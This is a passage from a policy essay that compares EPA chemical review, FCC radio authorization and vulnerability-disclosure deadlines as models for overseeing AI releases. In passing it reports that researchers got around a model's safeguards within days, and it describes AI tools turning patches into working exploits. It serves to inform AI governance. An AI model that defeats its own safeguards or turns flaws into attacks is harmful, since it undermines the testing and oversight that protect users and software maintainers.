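Even under the new default, the EPA's strictness evidently depended a great deal on the policies of the people running it. Excluding withdrawn notices, the agency cleared 77% without restrictions in fiscal 2019 but only 19% in fiscal 2023, under the same statute.

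The 2016 law was not the only cause of the fall in notices. In October 2018 the fee for a notice rose from $2,500 to $16,000, and submissions then fell by about half, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Tracking Progress* (2023). But submissions had already dropped to 416 in fiscal 2017. Some companies may have rushed to file before the law changed, or given up on chemicals they expected the agency to restrict.

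The delays are easier to attribute to the change, because companies no longer had the right to start when the period ended. In every full year from 2017 to 2021, more than half of completed reviews took over 180 days, and in 2018 the figure was 89%. Of the 446 cases pending in January 2026, 409 had been under review for more than 90 days and 307 for at least a year. Part of that time was spent waiting for companies. In April 2025 the EPA needed more information or a signature from the company in 136 of 427 pending cases.

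### Why the reviews take so long

Under the 2016 law, the number of formal findings the EPA makes each year has risen by about half, from about 123 (20% of 617 notices) to 179 (100% of 179 notices). The EPA says its workload rose about fivefold because it went from making findings on 20% of notices to 100%, but that assumes the number of notices stayed the same. The workload was much heavier in the early years. In fiscal 2017 the agency received 416 notices, and it had also restarted its reviews of the 334 cases pending when the law changed. By January 2017 about 600 cases were in the queue.

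The staff did not grow to match. The EPA's chemicals office had about 300 full-time employees in 2018 and 305 in fiscal 2022, when it estimated it needed 374. In June 2022 the division for new chemicals had two specialists in assessing risks to human health. Its parent office estimated the programme had half the resources it needed.

GAO accepted that the EPA was short of staff but also blamed poor planning. In its 2025 report, it found that the new chemicals division did not follow most of the key practices for managing a programme, such as identifying the resources needed to reach each goal. Late information from companies causes further delay because reviewers have to redo their risk assessments, sometimes more than once. In the first half of fiscal 2025, the agency completed 80 repeat assessments for notices and exemption requests, compared with 178 first assessments.

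An approval requirement need not cause long delays. The EPA reviews genetically modified microorganisms under the same section of the law, and each year from 2017 to May 2022 it finished between 65% and 97% of these reviews within 90 days. There were usually a few dozen a year at most, and nearly all the microbes passed without restrictions, so they were probably easier to judge than new chemicals.

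### The dispute over the new rule

Manufacturers argue that the delays keep better chemicals off the market. Industry groups told GAO that new chemicals are typically safer than those they replace, so a slow review can prolong exposure to an older hazard. The head of the EPA's chemicals office agreed in 2022 that delays had held back new chemicals, including some meant to replace riskier ones. Of 19 manufacturers that GAO interviewed for its 2025 report, 16 had experienced delays, 11 said the review process had harmed relations with customers and 10 said it had hurt them financially. The sample was small, and GAO did not check all of the manufacturers' claims.

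An environmental health group told GAO that speed was the wrong measure, because Congress wanted a thorough evaluation before a chemical entered commerce. The group thought companies could shorten the wait by submitting more complete information at the start. In August 2026 more than 30 scientists, health professionals and advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the law, according to SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026).

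A formal finding also gives outsiders a decision to challenge. In August 2026, two nonprofits sued over the EPA's approval of two chemicals for making semiconductors (Bergeson, 2026, *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*). If the EPA had let the 90 days run out under the old law, the nonprofits would probably have had nothing to contest.

The available figures cannot settle the argument. They show how long companies wait and how often the EPA imposes restrictions, but not how many injuries those restrictions prevent or how many safer products arrive late.

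The EPA has tried to speed up its reviews. In an August 2025 press release, it said it had completed risk assessments for 106 low-volume exemption requests in two months (EPA, 2025). These exemptions let a company make up to 10,000 kilograms of a chemical a year without the full notice, and the EPA has 30 days to review each request. It was still exceeding that limit in mid-2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026). The total backlog stood at 571 on 1 June, only 13 fewer than in January.

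The agency completed 135 full reviews in fiscal 2025, down from 165 the year before, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. For notices received that year, 18 decisions took less than six months on average, which the firm saw as a hopeful sign. But that average excludes the slower cases from the same year, which were still pending.

Congress spent much of 2026 considering changes. *House GOP unveils sweeping chemical law reforms* (Borst, 2026) reports that a House Republican draft from January would make it harder for the EPA to ask for more time. A Senate draft followed in February. Both would renew the agency's power to charge fees, which was due to expire on 30 September. The fees paid for roughly a quarter of the new chemicals programme. *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* (Aidala, 2026) describes how Democrats then won both chambers in November.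 The House draft is therefore probably less likely to pass in its present form.

If Congress required approval for AI releases instead of notice, without adding staff, developers could expect a similar queue, especially because the main testing unit is so small. Keeping the notice would avoid the queue, but experience with chemicals before 2016 suggests that many models would go on sale after a quick screening or none. The chemical figures don't show which outcome would do more harm, and they don't rule out an approval system with enough staff to keep up.

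## FCC authorization of radio equipment

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio communication in the United States, leaves most of the checking of new equipment to manufacturers and private companies. At the EPA, by contrast, one office has to examine every notice of a new chemical, which causes a backlog. The FCC has no fixed waiting period, so a new phone can go on sale the day it is authorized, whether the checks took a week or half a year.

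The checks were originally meant to stop devices from interfering with one another. Almost all electronics give off some radio energy, and a badly designed product can disrupt a neighbour's Wi-Fi or an emergency channel. Since 2022 the FCC has also used authorization to keep out equipment on its *Covered List*, a list of products that security agencies consider an unacceptable risk.

### Two routes to market

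The current rules, in eCFR's *Equipment Authorization Procedures*, give suppliers two routes. One is a *supplier's declaration of conformity*, in which the manufacturer or importer has the product tested, keeps the results and declares that the product complies. This is the usual route for devices without a transmitter, such as a computer monitor. The supplier gives the FCC no notice and sends it nothing unless asked. The company making the declaration must be in the United States, where the agency can reach it. *Authorization of Radiofrequency Equipment* (2017) explains that the FCC created this route by merging two older self-approval procedures.

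Phones, Wi-Fi routers and most other transmitters need *certification*. An accredited laboratory tests the device, usually using a single unit, and takes measurements such as the transmitter's power and how much energy it emits outside the permitted frequencies. The manufacturer must also confirm that the device keeps people's exposure to radio energy within the limits.

The manufacturer then sends the test report, diagrams and photographs to a *telecommunication certification body*, a private organisation that the FCC recognises. If the body finds that the device can meet the technical rules, it issues a grant that names both itself and the FCC. In the United States, CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, designates these bodies.

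The FCC adopted rules for private certification in December 1998, according to its *TCB Program Roles and Responsibilities* (2008). In 2015 it shifted all application processing to the private certification bodies, hoping to spend the time saved on enforcement.

The rules set no minimum or maximum time for certification, so an ordinary application takes as long as the laboratory and the certification body need. For example, a company that finishes its tests on 1 March, applies the next day and receives a grant on 12 March can start selling on 12 March, once the grant appears on the FCC's website. If the certification body never answers, the company cannot sell the product, but it can choose a different body for its next product.

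### Sales and imports before the grant

eCFR's *Marketing of Radio-frequency Devices* allows companies to advertise a product and sign conditional sales contracts before they have a grant, as long as they tell buyers that delivery depends on authorization. After they finish laboratory testing and submit the application, they may also ship products that need certification to warehouses and shops. Each box must carry a label forbidding anyone to display or operate the device or deliver it to a customer, and the company must be able to get every unit back if certification fails. The law firm Wiley notes in *Industry Beware!* that these exceptions make it easier to raise money through crowdfunding.

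A company may import up to 4,000 units for testing or product development without FCC authorization, according to the regulations on CustomsMobile.

The developer of a hosted AI model could prepare similarly, by loading the model onto its servers and signing up customers while a check was under way. Sending the weights to distributors early would be riskier because, unlike a shop that returns a sealed box of routers, a distributor that returns the weights may have kept a copy.

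### What the Commission can still do

The FCC has several powers before and after it grants an authorization, and most of the fixed periods in its rules start only when a product may already be on sale.

| Event | Who acts | Time in the rules | Until somebody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary certification | Certification body | No deadline | No sale |
| Certification of unusual technology | FCC must agree to the grant | No deadline | No sale |
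| Setting a grant aside | FCC or certification body | 30 days from the grant | Sales continue |
| Request for a sample or records | Manufacturer | 21 days | Sales continue, but lateness can bring penalties |
| Revocation for a false statement about the Covered List | Company replies, then FCC decides | 10 days for the reply | Sales continue |
| Limiting an existing grant for listed equipment | Public comments, then FCC decides | At least 30 days for comments | Sales continue |

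A certification body needs the FCC's agreement before it can issue a grant for new or unusual technologies, which the FCC publishes in a *pre-approval guidance* list. A body that receives an application for a listed technology must send the FCC the relevant documents and describe the issues. The FCC may also test a sample itself.

The FCC (2026) acknowledged in an April order that this guidance "can take several months". The order gives two figures for the workload in 2025, 1,202 "items" and about 3,369 applications, without explaining the difference. It also creates a faster queue for products tested in the United States or in countries with reciprocal agreements, and directs staff to publish processing times. A frontier model would presumably belong on a list of unusual technologies, so the wait for guidance may be a better comparison for AI than the quick private grant.

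The certification body or the FCC can set aside a grant within 30 days of issuing it if the device does not comply. In the example above, that period would end on 11 April, a month after sales began. For a merger, the 30 days come before the deal. The FCC can wait until after sales begin because a few weeks of interference from a new device rarely do lasting damage, and the company can stop selling it.

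After that, the FCC has to revoke the grant, usually through the same procedure it uses to revoke a radio station's licence. It can do so if the application contained false statements, if the product does not match the company's description, or if the FCC learns something that would have justified refusing the application. In 2024 it also proposed the maximum civil penalties against a Chinese maker of doorbell cameras for false statements in its application.

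Certification bodies must also retest some of the products they have approved. The FCC's April order mentions a sampling rate of 5% of a body's grants, which bodies find awkward because they cannot predict how many grants they will issue in a year. The agency may ask the manufacturer for a unit, or for a voucher to get one from a shop, which makes it harder for the manufacturer to supply a specially prepared sample. Officials could similarly test a hosted AI model through an ordinary customer account to see whether the public version behaves like the one they saw before release.

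The rules for changing a device after certification also depend on measurements. A manufacturer can alter the device, including its software, without filing anything if the change does not worsen the reported emissions. If the change worsens them but keeps them within the limits, the manufacturer must submit new test results and wait for an acknowledgement. These rules are simpler than the FDA's change plans for medical software because the manufacturer does not have to predict its updates.

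### How a technical check became a security control

A grant shows only that a device can meet the FCC's technical rules. The tests measure radio emissions, so a router could pass even if it secretly let a foreign government read its owner's traffic.

In 2021 Congress repurposed the existing authorization system by telling the FCC to stop authorizing equipment on the Covered List, which the agency publishes under a 2019 law. The agency adopted the ban in 2022, according to the FCC's *Third Report and Order and Third Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). The ban covered telecommunications and video surveillance equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, as well as equipment from Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera for certain uses, such as guarding critical infrastructure. In 2024 a federal appeals court found the FCC's definition of critical infrastructure "unjustifiably broad",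 and the agency adopted a new one in July 2026.

The FCC must base each entry on a determination by one of a few other sources, such as a national security agency or the Commerce Department, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *FCC Adds New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers, Signaling the Administration's Shifting ICTS Approach* (2026). The FCC can enforce these determinations because nearly every electronic product needs its authorization.

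Rules published in August 2025 bar the FCC from recognising a test laboratory in which a "prohibited entity" holds a stake of 10% or more. Prohibited entities include foreign adversaries and companies on the Covered List or several other government lists. The agency worried that a hostile government could influence test results or steal the designs of products not yet on sale. By the end of April 2026, it had withdrawn recognition from 21 laboratories over several months.

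The industry had come to rely heavily on laboratories that the FCC could not easily hold accountable. In 2024, American laboratories tested only 3.6% of the devices that received FCC identification numbers, and laboratories in countries with mutual recognition agreements tested another 12.5%. An AI authority that relied on private testers would also need to decide who may own them, because a tester with early access to a model could steal it as well as misjudge it.

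The list has since grown from named suppliers to whole classes of product. The FCC added foreign-made drones in December 2025 and foreign-made consumer routers in March 2026. Power inverters and advanced mobile robots followed in July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*. Since 13 October the ban has also covered some products from other manufacturers if they contain certain computing components from a listed company. Later that month the FCC kept two products off the market because they contained chips from a Huawei subsidiary, according to Wiley's *Covered List Roundup*.

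Makers of foreign-produced equipment in the listed classes can apply to the Department of War or Homeland Security for an exemption, but they must submit a plan to set up or expand manufacturing in the United States. The government presents this requirement as a way to make supply chains more secure, but it also makes market access depend on where a company invests. A release rule for AI could acquire extra purposes in the same way.

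### Acting on day zero

A list can take effect immediately because officials have already made the judgment. When a company applies for certification, the certification body only has to find out who made the product, where they made it and what is inside. With a waiting period, officials cannot decide on the first day because they need time to learn about a product they have not seen.

Suppose a company had applied on 20 March 2026 to certify a new foreign-made home router. The FCC added such routers to the list on 23 March. If the list changes before certification is granted, applicants must confirm again that their equipment is permitted, so the company could no longer get the router certified without an exemption. Nobody needed to test that router or show that it was dangerous.

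Speed has made the FCC's listings less accurate. The FCC listed foreign-made drones on 22 December 2025 and temporarily removed some of them on 7 January, after the Department of War decided that they did not pose an unacceptable risk. It later removed toy drones as well. The July listing of inverters was also too broad, and the agency narrowed it in August (Casper, 2026, *FCC Narrows Covered List Restrictions on Foreign Power Inverters*). Officials saved time by not examining each product, but companies then had to wait for them to correct the list.

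The router ban also nearly stopped security updates for millions of existing routers. A rule from October 2025 barred manufacturers from modifying equipment on the FCC's list, even if they had certified it earlier. When the FCC added foreign-made routers to the list, it waived the rule for security updates the same day. The waiver now lasts until 2029. An AI rule that froze a model on day zero would need a similar exception, or the developer could not fix the fault that had alarmed officials.

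Existing products are harder to remove. Shops can normally keep selling models that the FCC authorized before the listing, and customers can keep using them. Since late 2025 the agency has been able to stop further imports and sales, but only after inviting comments. According to Pillsbury (2026), it first proposed this for older equipment from companies such as Huawei, with comments due by 6 May 2026. The ban followed in June, according to the testing company BACL's *Recent 2026 Covered List Changes* (2026). Hikvision has asked a federal appeals court to review the order that created this power.

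A list would help with AI if the main worry were who had built a model. The government could, for example, forbid power companies to use models from a particular foreign developer. A list would help much less with an unexpectedly capable model from a trusted American company, the situation the notice window is meant for.

### Private assessors inside AI companies

In autumn 2026, AI companies began letting outside assessors work much more closely with them. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to its employees'. It compared them to examiners stationed inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

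OpenAI followed in November, reaching agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

These assessors may learn far more than a radio certifier, which usually sees one finished unit and a file of measurements. People who work inside a company for months could notice that staff are already relying on an unreleased model, or that a safety test was rushed. A reviewer with only a 30-day window just before release could easily miss both.

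AI companies' assessors have much less power than radio certification bodies. A radio manufacturer cannot sell its product until a certification body approves it, while Anthropic and OpenAI can release a model whatever their assessors think. Comparing the assessors to bank examiners also overstates their power, because examiners work for public authorities that can order a bank to change its practices, whereas the AI companies choose whom to admit and negotiate the terms. A critical report could still embarrass a company into delaying a release, but only if the assessors finish it in time and the company does not hold up publication.

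The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests instead using federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which work for government under long-term contracts. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they would not depend on money from the developers whose models they assessed. They also have secure facilities and technical staff, and some already work with the agencies responsible for the AI order.

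The proposal is partly a response to the NSA both setting the classified threshold and deciding which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists argues that nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. Research centres could provide a second opinion, while federal agencies would keep the final decision. But these centres have contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the NSA than of developers. The proposal also acknowledges that another assessor would add time, which matters when the whole window is at most 30 days.

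### A limit that anyone can measure

Like England's private building approvers, radio certifiers depend on fees from applicants, so they are not fully independent. The FCC reduces the risk of lax approvals by requiring each certifier to be reassessed at least every two years. If it suspects that a certifier is approving bad equipment, it can require all of that certifier's applications to go through pre-approval guidance for at least 30 days.

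The arrangement also works because the limits are public numbers. If the limit at some frequency is 100 microvolts per metre and a laboratory measures 80, the device passes. A second laboratory should get nearly the same result from an identical unit, so a certifier that regularly approves products that exceed the limits risks being caught.

AI assessors have no agreed number of this kind. A model's score on a hacking test depends on which tools it has, how many attempts it gets and how skilfully someone prompts it. Amazon's researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards within days, despite earlier testing. Even a repeatable score would leave assessors to decide how much danger is acceptable. Two honest assessors could therefore reach opposite conclusions, and an outsider would struggle to tell an honest mistake from a favour to the developer.

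The FCC similarly had no way to measure whether a router was safe from spying by a foreign government, so it relied on lists of suppliers and product classes.

Supporters of the executive order could reply that its classified benchmark provides the missing limit. The government could run the same test on every model under the same conditions, with a fixed threshold. Research centres with cleared staff could repeat the test, which would partly answer the objection about independence. This could make AI testing more like a radio measurement, at least for hacking ability.

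A transmitter that exceeds its radio limit cannot go on sale, whereas an AI model that crosses the classified threshold only qualifies for voluntary government access. To work like a radio limit, the classified test would need a second threshold that separated models fit for release from those that were not, taking their safeguards into account, and a law that made the result binding. Radio manufacturers can also test a design against the published limits months before they apply, which AI developers cannot do with a classified test.

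## The 90-day deadline for disclosing software flaws

Most software is released without the kind of outside check that a radio transmitter gets, and people keep finding flaws in it for years. A researcher who finds one usually tells the maker privately and publishes the details after a set deadline. This practice is called *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, and its best-known deadline is 90 days. In November 2026, two prominent finders of flaws, Google's Project Zero team and Anthropic, announced that they would shorten their deadlines to as little as 30 days.

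In the other regimes, a company notifies an authority about its own product. With software flaws, an outsider notifies the company or volunteers responsible for a product that people already use, and usually no regulator hears about it. The deadline puts pressure on the recipients because the flaw will become public whether or not they have fixed it. The deadline is a custom among researchers, not a legal requirement.

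### From private report to publication

The researcher writes a technical description of the flaw, often with code that demonstrates it, and sends it to the maker. The maker checks whether the flaw is real and dangerous, a step called triage, then writes, tests and releases a patch. Users install the patch, some of them months late. Finally, the researcher publishes the details, which help defenders check their systems and other researchers look for similar mistakes.

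When a software maker never answers, the researcher can turn to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled such reports since 1988. The center starts planning for publication 45 days after it first tries to reach the maker, according to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, so a maker can't delay publication by ignoring its email.

The recipient of a flaw report learns much more than most of the authorities in the other regimes, since a good report contains nearly everything the researcher knows about the flaw. But the recipient cannot delay publication and can only ask for more time. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows the team to delay publication to prevent very widespread harm, and the team has made five such exceptions in 12 years. The longest was for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors,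 which stayed private for 216 days.

Because the deadline is a custom, finders can choose a different one or none. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) has no fixed timeline, and the company usually publishes only with the maker's consent. So far, governments have mostly given advice. In July 2026 cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Japan and the Netherlands recommended that companies acknowledge reports within two or three business days, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026).

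### How 45 days became 90

CERT/CC adopted its 45-day deadline on 9 October 2000, according to *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Hernan, 2000), an announcement to a security mailing list. The deadline applied whether or not a patch existed, though CERT/CC could move it if attackers were already using the flaw or if the repair required changing a technical standard. CERT/CC explains in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* that 45 days is already tough for a large organisation and that a shorter deadline "won't realistically help the problem".

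Many researchers instead let the maker choose the disclosure date. Google's researchers did so for over a decade, and Project Zero (2019) reports that many fixes took more than six months and some flaws were never fixed. Google (2010) suggested 60 days as a reasonable upper limit for fixing critical flaws in widely used software. Project Zero, which started in 2014 and looks for flaws in products from Google and other companies, set a 90-day deadline.

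Google (2015) called 90 days a middle-of-the-road figure. CERT/CC allowed 45 days, Yahoo 90, and the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers, 120. Google thought 90 days suited "the current state of the industry". It therefore based the deadline on a judgement about how quickly software makers could work, not on how long a flaw was likely to stay secret.

Google's strictness soon caused a public dispute. According to Threatpost's *Google Adds Grace Period to Disclosure Policy*, Google published one Microsoft flaw when a patch was reportedly two days away. In February 2015, Google added a 14-day grace period for software makers that had already scheduled a patch, and stopped deadlines from expiring on weekends.

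A patch protects only the people who install it, and makers then complained that Project Zero was publishing details too soon after a patch was released. In 2020 the team tried waiting the full 90 days even if a patch came early, hoping that makers would patch sooner to give users more time to install it. Willis (2021) reported no significant shift in when makers released patches. From 2021 Project Zero therefore gave makers 90 days to produce a patch and, if they met the deadline, kept the details private for another 30 days while users installed it.

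Willis expected this "90+30" rule to be a starting point and thought the team could probably move to 84+28 in 2022. (Multiples of seven keep deadlines off weekends.) Instead, the team kept 90+30 until November 2026. The main change before then came in July 2025, when Project Zero began announcing within about a week that it had reported a flaw. Willis explained that phone makers, for example, often depend on a chip supplier's patch and need to know that one may be coming. The announcement gives the product and the deadline but no technical details.

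### How fast makers fixed their flaws

Project Zero has kept unusually good records. The table uses figures from Schoen (2022) and covers flaws that Project Zero reported under the 90-day deadline from 2019 to 2021 and that makers had fixed by early 2022.

| Maker | Flaws fixed | Fixed by day 90 | Average days to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 84 | 73 | 69 |
| Microsoft | 80 | 61 | 83 |
| Google | 56 | 53 | 44 |
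| Linux | 25 | 24 | 25 |
| Adobe | 19 | 15 | 65 |
| Oracle | 7 | 3 | 109 |
| All makers | 346 | 294 | 61 |

The average time to fix a flaw fell from 67 days in 2019 to 54 in 2020 and 52 in 2021. Makers also missed fewer deadlines than when Project Zero began. Of the first 154 flaws they fixed, 85% had a patch within 90 days. Willis (2020) reports that makers fixed 97.7% of flaws under the deadline in 2019. Of 2,131 flaws, the team had published only 95 without a patch by July 2025.

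The deadline probably caused some of this improvement. One company responded 40% faster over seven years to reports about the same product, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates in response to the policy. But there is no comparison group, and Schoen warns that the samples are small and that researchers' choice of targets can shift the averages.

Schoen also suspects that makers handle Project Zero's reports faster than other people's because they know the team will publish. This is evidence that deadlines work, but it also suggests that some makers met them by postponing other repairs. Project Zero acknowledges that some makers have put its reports ahead of those without a deadline. The averages therefore probably overstate the overall gain in security.

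Of the makers in the table, only Linux averaged less than 30 days. Google's own average in 2021 was 53 days. These figures come from a period when makers had 90 days and little help from AI, so they don't show how fast the same companies could work now. Still, meeting a 30-day deadline would require a large change.

### The deadlines announced in November 2026

Project Zero announced its new policy on 13 November. The team will publish every flaw a fixed number of days after reporting it, whether or not the maker has a patch (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). The deadline is 90 days at first, then 60 from 2 February 2027 and 30 from 3 January 2028. The policy removes the grace period and the extra 30 days for installing patches. Flaws that attackers are already using still have a seven-day deadline.

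The effect depends on when the maker releases its patch. The table shows the day on which Project Zero would publish the details.

| Rule | Patch on day 20 | Patch on day 47 | Patch on day 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 to November 2026 | Day 50 | Day 77 | Day 110 |
| From 13 November 2026 | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| From 2 February 2027 | Day 60 | Day 60 | Day 60, 20 days before the patch |
| From 3 January 2028 | Day 30 | Day 30, 17 days before the patch | Day 30, 50 days before the patch |

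If a maker patches a flaw on day 20, users currently have 70 days to install the patch before publication, compared with 30 under the old rule. By 2028, that period will fall to ten days.

Three days after Project Zero, Anthropic shortened its own deadlines in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). For reports sent from 1 January 2027, makers will have 30 days to fix flaws of high or critical severity and 45 days for the rest, down from 90 for both. Unlike Project Zero, Anthropic will still allow time to install patches. It will wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, down from 45.

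Anthropic also allows itself more exceptions. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* lets a maker ask for 14 more days if it is making progress. If a maker doesn't respond within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. Anthropic will negotiate a timetable for software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run critical infrastructure.

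The same serious flaw could therefore become public on three different dates. If the finder reported it on 1 March 2027 and nobody granted an extension, Anthropic's deadline would fall on 31 March, CERT/CC's on 15 April and Project Zero's on 30 April.

### How long a flaw stays secret

A private deadline makes sense if only the finder and the maker know about the flaw. Anthropic argues that this has become less likely, because when one AI model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Silvanovich makes the same argument. Anthropic reports that the rate of rediscovery is rising, but neither source gives a figure.

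Most of the public evidence consists of individual cases. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, reported a flaw that let an online shop's customers pay nothing and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. This case may not be typical, because such a flaw is probably easier to find than a subtle mistake in a browser.

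A Linux case from spring 2026 is more worrying. Researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed with the organisations that distribute Linux to keep a serious flaw private for five days. Within hours, other people who had independently found the same class of flaw published it, before any distributor had a patch ready. Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours. A related flaw had become public a week earlier and presumably prompted many people to look in the same place, but AI tools make it easier for many people to join such a search.

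A patch can reveal a flaw, since an attacker can compare the old code with the new and work out what the maker repaired. Anand did this for the web framework React using a language model and had a working attack in 30 minutes, which used to take experienced people days. Silvanovich considers it reasonable, if imperfect, to assume that no time passes between a patch and an attack. If that is right, withholding the details for 30 days after a patch keeps them mainly from defenders.

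Open-source projects are especially exposed because the repair often appears in public code before users can install it. In Schoen's figures for three open-source browser projects, this gap averaged 37 days. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can use such public clues to develop attacks, which makes private embargoes less useful to these projects.

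Silvanovich's last reason is that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate with the maker over each one. That is a good reason for a rule simple enough to automate, but a poor reason to shorten the deadline, since the makers also have more flaws to deal with.

### Maintainers who cannot keep up

Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free data-transfer tool with many billions of installations. In his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), he described two waves of AI-generated reports. The first wave was mostly invented, citing functions that did not exist and crashes that never happened, and in February 2026 he stopped paying rewards for reports. The second wave was harder to handle because the reports were mostly competent, and a plausible report takes longer to assess.

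He says that deciding whether a report describes a real security problem takes hours or days, while the repair is usually quick. He also quotes an example from Contrast Security, which sells security tools. An AI scan of one large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000 in staff time, about 400 times as much as the scan.

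In a Linux Foundation survey, maintainers of large open-source projects ranked burnout as their top concern (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). Several maintainers have told Anthropic that they are short of capacity, and some have asked it to send reports more slowly.

Anthropic's backlog also suggests that 30 days will be too short for some software makers. Anthropic still holds serious flaws that it reported more than 90 days ago and has not published, and it is now giving the makers of the affected software 30 more days. Zorz (2026) observes in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that these flaws have already outlasted a deadline three times as long as the new one.

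A deadline can make a large company move engineers from other work, but a volunteer project may not have anyone to reassign. Project Zero's success with companies such as Apple and Microsoft is therefore weak evidence that deadlines work for small projects. Software makers also warned Project Zero that some of them may stop trying to meet a deadline if it is unachievable.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the best deadline depends on how likely attackers are to find a flaw on their own and what share of makers would miss the shorter deadline. Suppose attackers have a 20% chance of finding a given flaw in any 30 days. Of 100 flaws, they would find 20 by day 30 and about 49 by day 90. If every maker released its fix on the day of the deadline, 29 more flaws would be fixed before attackers found them under a 30-day deadline than under a 90-day one. But if no maker had a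 fix by day 30, publication would reveal all 100 flaws to attackers, 51 more than they would have found by day 90.

On these assumptions, the 30-day deadline does better as long as fewer than 36% of makers miss it. If attackers have only a 5% chance of finding the flaw each month, that limit falls to about 10%. The calculation is crude because it counts every discovery as equally harmful and every published flaw as useful to attackers, but it shows why the missing figures on rediscovery matter.

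Project Zero used to reject that last assumption, arguing that publishing a few unpatched flaws hardly helped attackers because turning a report into a reliable attack took considerable skill and work. It now defends its new policy partly by arguing that AI has made such work much faster, which weakens the old case for publishing without a patch. Silvanovich accepts that publishing too early could harm users, and cites this as a reason for moving to 30 days in stages.

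Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, thinks attackers probably face the same bottleneck as maintainers, since both must work out which of a model's many findings are real. Valsorda, who used to lead security for the programming language Go, also thinks secrecy matters much less than it did, because attackers can use their own models to find the same flaws. He sees the job now as assessing and repairing flaws quickly.

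Finders can do some of that work before they send anything. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Anthropic has a person review each finding before it applies the new deadlines, includes a suggested patch where it can, and tries to agree on a pace before sending a project many reports. If assessing reports is the slow part, these measures probably help a small project more than another month would. Fox (2026) of Red Hat, which distributes Linux, argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that the speed of AI cannot override the need for a process based on people and trust.

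### When European authorities must be told

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of hardware and software sold in the EU to tell the authorities about any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. The duty also covers organisations that support open-source software, to the extent that they are involved in developing such products. The rest of the act takes full effect in December 2027, according to *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026).

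According to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), once the maker becomes aware of the attack, it has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification with an initial assessment. The final report is due no later than 14 days after a patch or other remedy is available. For a severe incident, the final report is due within a month of the 72-hour notification.

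Suppose a company learns at 9 a.m. on 1 October that criminals are exploiting a flaw in its smart lock. Its early warning is due by 9 a.m. on 2 October and the fuller notification by 9 a.m. on 4 October. If it releases a patch on 20 October, the final report is due by 3 November. None of these deadlines covers the patch itself, so a slow repair also delays the final report.

The reports go through a single online platform to the maker's national cyber-incident team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team normally passes them on without delay to its counterparts in other EU countries where the product is available. In exceptional circumstances it may hold them back, which limits how many people know about an unpatched flaw.

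Most flaws that researchers report privately fall outside this duty, because nobody has evidence of an attack. The European rule therefore works alongside the researchers' deadlines. It is more like the incident-reporting rules in California's and New York's AI laws than like notice before a release, because the authority learns of a flaw only after something has gone wrong.

The United States relies on volunteers for this kind of coordination. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that the AI executive order called for. Open-source groups and operators of critical infrastructure can use it to share the work of scanning software, confirm findings, avoid duplicates and decide which patches matter most. If it works, it could ease some of the pressure on maintainers, who now receive reports of the same flaw from several people.

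### A head start with Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic applied the reasoning behind coordinated disclosure to a whole model. It gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had anything comparable. By July the programme, called Glasswing, had found 6,202 apparent flaws of high or critical severity in more than 1,000 open-source projects. About 91% of those that people had checked were real.

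In an ordinary disclosure, the finder knows of one flaw and tells the party that can repair it. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic held a tool that could find thousands of flaws in products from makers around the world, most of whom had no access to it. A maker outside the programme had to wait for somebody inside to scan its code and report any flaws. Each patch also gave outsiders a clue about what the model had found.

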